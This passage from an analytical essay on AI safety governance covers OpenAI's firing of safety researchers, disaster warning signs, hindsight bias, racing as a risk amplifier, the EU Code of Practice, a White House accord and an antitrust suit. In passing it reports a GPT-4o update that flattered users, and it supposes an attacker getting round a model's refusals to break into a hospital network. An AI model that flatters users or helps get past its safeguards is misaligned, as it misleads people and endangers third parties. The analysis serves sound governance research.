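- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
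- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni disagree with OpenAI mainly about whether the rules were clear. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both sides could be partly right. A company can have a clear rule against sharing secrets and still leave staff unsure how much to tell an investigator it has invited to examine them.

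If OpenAI's account is correct, it was enforcing information security, one of the layers of defense that Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend. If the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI punished people for doing their jobs. Their warning about fear holds up fairly well either way, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to do themselves, even if OpenAI has legal reasons for not giving details about former staff.

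The evidence that the remaining employees are afraid comes from the three people the company fired, who are hardly neutral. Staff spoke out before October. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The researchers also worry that OpenAI will use the firings as an excuse to restrict outside evaluators, whom its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The access it gives evaluators will be better evidence than either side's statements.

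### Warning signs from older disasters

These cases look less unusual beside the disasters that Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) examine in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that in most disasters, people knew about the hazards beforehand and didn't act. They also describe six warning signs.

| Warning sign | Past case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | NASA lost track of the temperatures at which Challenger could safely fly | Companies treat good benchmark scores as safety |
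| Bad incentives | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers can't veto a launch |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which later sank | Companies talk of an "AI race" and release test versions for essential uses |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model after a stress test gave an unwelcome result | Companies sideline research on harms, or send it through lawyers and publicists |
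| Safe parts in an unsafe system | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as designed interacted disastrously | Companies rely on filters and on certifying models |
| Passing responsibility down | Prosecutors charged the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash | Companies put a "human in the loop", who then takes the blame |

The GPT-4o update fits the fifth sign closely, because changes that each looked good alone caused trouble when combined. It also fits the first, because OpenAI trusted tests that didn't measure the problem. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner resembles the scattered knowledge at NASA. The dismissals count as "no bad news" only if the researchers are right about why they happened.

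"Permanent rush" is easy to confuse with racing, but it can come from deadlines rather than competitors. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a safety test until late at night so that the plant could keep supplying nearby factories, which had quotas to meet by the end of the quarter. An AI company's own release calendar could create the same kind of pressure.

The column on AI has much weaker support than the one on past disasters. For AI, Kroll and colleagues mostly offer short descriptions and a few well-known failures, such as a health care model that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of need. They don't count how many AI companies show each sign or check whether those companies have more accidents.

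Kroll and colleagues also draw a different lesson from these disasters than Hendrycks and his colleagues, who stress how poorly developers understand their models. Kroll's group thinks that AI isn't so new, that ordinary safety science applies to it, and that talk of existential risk distracts from this. Both groups count organizational failure as a source of risk, but only Hendrycks and his colleagues would expect it to end in human extinction.

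*Unsafe at any AUC* explains why permission to object isn't enough. Engineers gave warnings about Challenger but had no power over the launch decision. Appointing an official critic achieves little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organization needs to agree in advance which concerns will settle a decision, so that people don't have to win the argument again each time.

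They give an example from the technology industry. At Google and elsewhere, engineers who keep services running agree with managers on a limit for each service's downtime, and new features have to wait if the service exceeds it. Managers can often overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterward. OpenAI's testers had no such rule in April 2025. They could voice their doubts, but the company then weighed these vague concerns against encouraging numbers.

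The arrangement works for downtime partly because outages cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues expect that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the company will keep this kind of commitment only under outside pressure, such as regulation.

### Is it only hindsight?

Skeptics can object that any accident looks like an organizational failure afterward. In a large company, somebody will have had doubts and somebody will have skipped a check, and an investigator who starts from the accident will find them. Successful launches also have doubters, who go unnoticed because nobody investigates those launches.

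A calculation with made-up numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that one update in ten turns out badly, and that testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An investigator who studied only bad updates would find an ignored warning nine times out of ten, and might well conclude that the managers were reckless. But the chance that an update is bad, given that testers have doubts about it, is only

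$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

Managers who ignored the doubts would therefore be right three times out of four, though it might still be wise to wait if a week's delay does little harm and a bad update does a lot. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o doesn't include how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so nobody can do this calculation with real numbers.

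Kroll and colleagues are open to this objection because they chose their cases from disasters. Their *Scorpion* example is an exception because it also includes the submarines that didn't sink. They report that since the Navy began a quality program for submarine hulls, the only covered submarine it has lost in an accident was the *Scorpion*, the one whose overhaul it cut short. But this comparison rests on a single loss, and the cause of the sinking remains disputed.

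The best reply to the objection is to judge a decision only by what people knew at the time, and to ask whether a specific, ordinary check would have changed the result. Under that rule, some accidents don't count as organizational failures. For example, ordinary play against strong opponents didn't reveal the weakness in the Go program KataGo, so it would be unfair to blame bad management for missing it.

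The GPT-4o update does count. Staff had discussed flattery before the launch, testers had expressed doubts, and a test for flattery was ordinary enough that OpenAI began adding one within days of withdrawing the update. The false police tip is a mixed case. The missing instruction about forms is easy to notice now but may not have been in July. But hindsight doesn't explain the delay in telling the police, because Anthropic knew by July 30 that some of its tests had unintentionally reached real systems, and more than two months passed before it told them.

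Companies can also look for warning signs before anything goes wrong. Kroll and colleagues recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the likely reasons. This makes it easier to voice doubts that would otherwise sound disloyal, and it leaves a dated record. If OpenAI's staff had written "it flatters people" in a premortem and the company had launched anyway, critics could cite that record instead of relying on hindsight.

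Records like these would also make the theory easier to test. If companies with more of the six warning signs later had no more accidents than the others, that would be evidence against the organizational explanation. This comparison would be difficult for AI because there are few leading developers and outsiders learn about most near misses only when a company chooses to publish them.

### What outside graders can see

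Some outsiders already try to assess how AI companies are run. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades developers in its AI Safety Index on subjects including governance and whistleblowing. Graders can check whether a company has a channel for reporting concerns and whether it publishes rules for the channel that forbid retaliation, but they can't easily check whether employees trust the channel enough to use it.

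For example, a grade based on OpenAI's written policies would have been the same the day before the dismissals and the day after, even if employees had become much more reluctant to speak.

Written policies can also replace the practices they describe. Kroll and colleagues cite research on organizations that set up only the procedures against sexual harassment needed to satisfy the rules, without necessarily reducing harassment. They argue that documents help when people use them to make decisions and when outside institutions can act on the information. A company that won't even write a whistleblowing policy is unlikely to have a strong safety culture, so a low grade for lacking one is much more informative than a high grade for having one.

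Investigators with access to a company's records can learn more, as Anthropic's fourth incident suggests. They could also measure things that are harder to produce through paperwork alone: how long incidents go unnoticed, how often a tester's objection delays a launch, and how employees' answers to the same anonymous questions change from year to year. Anthropic has already disclosed two such figures, the 81 days before it reported the police tip and the seven months before it found the January incident. Comparing companies would require some care, because a developer that never searched its transcripts would have no delays to report.

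## Is racing a source of risk or something that worsens other risks?

An auditor who discovers that a company cut its safety tests short to beat a rival could either list this as a separate risk or raise the estimates for the risks already listed. The choice affects whether anyone has to deal with the race and whether the company counts the same harm twice.

### Why call racing an amplifier?

Grey and Segerie classify AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or the way AI becomes part of larger systems such as financial markets. They treat racing as an amplifier because it makes all three kinds of risk worse. When companies hurry, criminals can get dangerous abilities before anyone has secured them, researchers have less time to check a model's goals, and AI spreads into essential services before society has adapted. Competition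 led trading firms, for example, to adopt high-speed algorithms before markets had adequate circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a similar view in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* by following possible catastrophes step by step. In many of their scenarios, an initiating event, such as a malfunction or an attack, spreads from one system to another unless a safeguard stops it. They write that competition often operates "through other mechanisms rather than as a separate initiating event". It can lead a company to test less, release sooner, accept smaller safety margins or give a model more access to outside systems.

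They don't leave competition out, though. Later in the paper they give it a pathway of its own, alongside misuse, misaligned AI and organizational failure, and they describe each pathway by the factors that might make it more dangerous. For misuse and competition, these are

$$\rho_{\text{misuse}} = f_{\text{misuse}}(C, X, M, W) \qquad \rho_{\text{comp}} = f_{\text{comp}}(C, X, D, W)$$

$\rho$ is a rough score for the danger, $C$ is the AI's capability, $X$ is its access to the outside world, $W$ is the weakness of the safeguards, $M$ is the severity of the misuse and $D$ is competitive pressure. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the functions, so the formulas amount to lists of things to investigate.

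In the formula for competition, $W$ and $D$ may overlap. If competitive pressure does its damage by weakening safeguards, $W$ already includes the effect of $D$, and an inspector who had measured the safeguards accurately would learn little more by asking about competitors. But outsiders usually can't measure a company's safeguards, so for them visible competition, such as a rival's launch announcement, is a useful warning sign even if competition has no separate effect.

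### Can racing do harm by itself?

One way to test whether something is only an amplifier is to imagine that every other source of risk has gone. If nobody wanted to misuse AI and every model worked as intended, releasing one in a hurry would do little damage. Racing between companies therefore looks like an amplifier. (A military race is a partial exception, because a government that fears falling behind may attack first with weapons that work perfectly.)

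If a factor counts as an amplifier whenever it causes harm only in combination with other factors, then most other entries on a list of AI risks are amplifiers too. A criminal can't do much with a model that has no dangerous abilities, and a model with dangerous abilities may do no harm if nobody misuses it and it has no harmful goals. The standard definitions of a risk source include contributing causes, so racing can be both a source and an amplifier.

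Grey and Segerie's amplifiers are also a mixed group. They include accidents, such as the loss of NASA's Venus probe Mariner 1 because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. The missing hyphen caused the loss directly rather than worsening some other danger. Their heading seems to cover important causes that don't fit the three main categories. That is reasonable in an introductory text, but it doesn't show that racing differs in kind from misuse.

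### What a separate category adds

The practical argument for giving racing a separate category is that it is a cause of risk people can act on. Companies often track their risks in a register, a table that gives each risk a row with an owner, a rating and a list of measures. Somebody has to report on racing if it has its own row, but if it appears only as a comment on the rows for misuse and misalignment, the owners of those rows can each treat it as someone else's responsibility.

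A race can also raise many risks at once, so that no single row shows how much it matters. Suppose a company expects its AI to cause $60 million of harm a year, and half of that would disappear if the company stopped racing:

| Risk | Expected harm per year | Part due to racing |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | $20 million | $10 million |
| Misaligned models | $20 million | $10 million |
| Failures in services that depend on the AI | $20 million | $10 million |
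| Total | $60 million | $30 million |

Ending the race would save $30 million, compared with $20 million for preventing all misuse. A company that looked only at the middle column might overlook the race.

The main objection to a separate category for racing is that it overlaps with the others, as the same figures illustrate. If the company added a fourth row for racing, with an expected harm of $30 million, the total would rise to $90 million even though nothing had become more dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses can be added even when the risks are linked, but only if no loss is counted twice.

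The right-hand column avoids double counting and still shows how much racing adds to risk. Uuk and colleagues partly do this by listing sources separately, although they didn't match the sources to risks. This approach requires estimating the share of risk due to racing, and there is little evidence of how any AI company would behave without rivals.

People who design taxonomies usually want categories that don't overlap, cover the whole field and help people decide what to do. If racing is classed as an amplifier, a harm caused by misuse doesn't also have to be classified under racing, but the amplifiers still overlap with each other. Grey and Segerie also list corporate indifference and collective action problems, both of which they attribute partly to competition.

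A taxonomy can classify racing as a source of risk or as something that worsens other risks, as long as it includes racing somewhere readers will look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, discusses racing among the obstacles to managing risk. A taxonomy that omits racing because it acts through other risks has a gap, since people reading an entry on misuse will rarely ask why a developer ended testing early.

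Whether to list racing as a risk category depends on how the taxonomy will be used. A researcher adding up risks should keep racing in a separate column to avoid counting the same accident twice. A regulator listing problems to work on loses little by making racing a category, because fixing two problems can be worthwhile even if either fix would prevent the same accident. A separate category also lets researchers ask experts about racing directly, as in the MIT-led survey, where experts rated it about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks.

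### One attack, three taxonomies

Suppose a developer plans six weeks of safety tests for a new model. After two weeks, a rival announces a launch date, so the developer cancels the remaining tests and releases its model. In those tests, outside experts would have looked for ways around the model's refusals. An attacker soon finds one and uses the model to break into a hospital's computer network, forcing the hospital to cancel operations for nine days.

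| Taxonomy | Classification | What it tells a risk manager to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Developer taxonomy: Google DeepMind's four risk areas | Misuse | The model's refusals, the monitoring of users and the attacker's access |
| Sorted by cause: Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Malicious use and AI race | The same things, plus the decision to end testing early |
| Sorted by harm: World Internet Conference | Misuse and crime, or critical systems | The hospital's defenses, its backups and the warnings that likely targets receive |

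All three classifications are correct. The developer taxonomy leads to the fastest repair, because the company can block the attacker and retrain the model on its own. But the next model may have a different weakness, which two weeks of tests could also miss.

Haste can also undermine the tests that a developer taxonomy depends on. If the shortened tests underestimated the model's skill at cyberattacks, a framework like Google DeepMind's might not have called for extra safeguards. In that case, the company would have released a dangerous model while following its own rules.

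Classifying risks by harm helps against attackers regardless of which company's model they use. It is most useful to hospitals and governments, because they can install backups in their own facilities and a risk manager at an AI company can't do it for them.

A taxonomy that sorts risks by cause can still leave out the developer. Slattery and colleagues' causal taxonomy would probably classify this attack as human, intentional and post-deployment, which describes the attacker. The race appears only if a taxonomy allows more than one cause or includes causes that came before the last person's wrongdoing.

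Even then, the risk manager shouldn't assume that longer tests would have prevented the attack. Suppose six weeks of testing catch 80% of weaknesses like this one and two weeks catch 30%, and that the longer tests catch everything the shorter ones do. Given that the short tests missed the weakness, the chance that the full tests would have caught it is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.3}{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.71$$

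If two weeks were enough to catch 70%, the answer would be only one in three, and better refusals might deserve more attention than longer tests. The company could run the canceled tests after the launch to find out, since choosing a label can't settle the question.

Even if tests find a weakness, the risk manager can't end the race. But the company can require a written decision from someone outside the product team before anyone shortens a test because of a rival. A government could set a minimum level of testing for every developer. The entry for racing is therefore most useful if it lists what the company can do alone separately from what needs a common rule.

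### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale, or "systemic", risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or by other methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15.

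The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* uses the standard definition of a risk source, which racing fits easily. But of the 37 sources on the Code's list, 24 are model abilities or tendencies, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making things up. The other 13 include a company's release strategy and weak infrastructure security, but not competition or company culture. The list isn't meant to be complete, so a developer could add racing voluntarily.

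A developer could hardly list racing as a systemic risk in itself, because the Code requires systemic risks to be specific to advanced capabilities. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

How a company is run matters much more in the Code's list of duties. Signatories promise to define who is responsible for risk at every level, and the Code presumes that a large company has done so if it divides the work appropriately like this:

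- A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management.
- Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them.
- Internal auditors check that the arrangements work, with outside help where appropriate.

These people must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares developers' own policies with these rules and with the Code's requirement that companies base release decisions on whether the risk is acceptable. It covers eight developers but lists a safety framework for only five.

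Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of letting employees challenge decisions. Other signs listed in the Code include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns.

Another sign is that a company doesn't fire or otherwise punish people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This sign wouldn't clearly cover a case like Tomek Korbak's at OpenAI, which concerned his communication with the nonprofit METR. The Code's drafters wanted stronger protections and recommended that the EU's AI Office set up a channel where whistleblowers can report.

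The Code mainly treats a developer's conduct as a matter of duty rather than a source of risk. Its glossary classes the rules on responsibility and culture as "governance mitigations", or ways to reduce a model's risks. Release strategies and infrastructure security are exceptions, because signatories must consider them when they look for sources of risk.

An inspector checking a duty would ask whether the company has a chief risk officer. To assess a risk, the company would have to estimate how likely that officer is to give in to pressure in the week after a rival's launch, and how much harm could follow. A company with such an officer might still have a high risk of harm.

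The hospital attack shows the same difference. If the developer had signed the Code, it would normally have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The report must describe the chain of events, which ought to include the canceled tests. But the required root cause analysis focuses on the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed, and the developer could probably cover those without mentioning its rival.

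### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also deals with how developers are run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed it on September 29, 2026. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, not only for machines far cleverer than people.

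The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the following dates, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
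| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these duties requires a company to assess how competition affects its decisions, and the commitments remain voluntary. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before the auditor reports on any of them.

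Common deadlines help in a race because if all six companies have to pay for auditors and safety teams at about the same time, none of them loses much ground to the others. This applies only to the costs that the accord covers, and a company can still gain time by testing less. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would make the duties harder to drop but wouldn't by itself require companies to assess racing.

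Researchers at MIT had a language model compare about 1,000 governance documents, mostly proposals from the US government, with the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository. "Governance failure", which covers weak regulation but not badly run companies, was among the five most covered categories. Competitive dynamics was in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The language model tended to overstate how much a document covered if it used words related to governance.

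### The antitrust lawsuit

Antitrust law assumes that competition is beneficial, while taxonomies that include racing treat the pressure to move fast as a danger. On September 18, 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

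American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but it generally lets a company slow down on its own. The subscribers would therefore have to prove that the companies had agreed on something, which is harder than proving that their leaders made similar speeches. Each company has a duty to make its business decisions independently, and it can breach that duty by coordinating with rivals to be cautious.

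An older case suggests that AI companies would find it difficult to defend an agreement not to race by arguing that racing is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to shoddy and unsafe work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defense, which is close to the modern argument about AI. The court thought that Congress, not the industry, should decide whether competition was too dangerous.

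Developers disagree about how much antitrust law limits their cooperation on safety. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both may be right about different kinds of cooperation, since agreeing on when to release models might harm customers, while sharing a method for testing them doesn't.

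In the hospital example, the risk manager's obvious response to a race is to call the rival and propose that both companies test for six weeks, but this is also the most legally risky response. A law that set the same testing minimum for every developer would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with a competitor.
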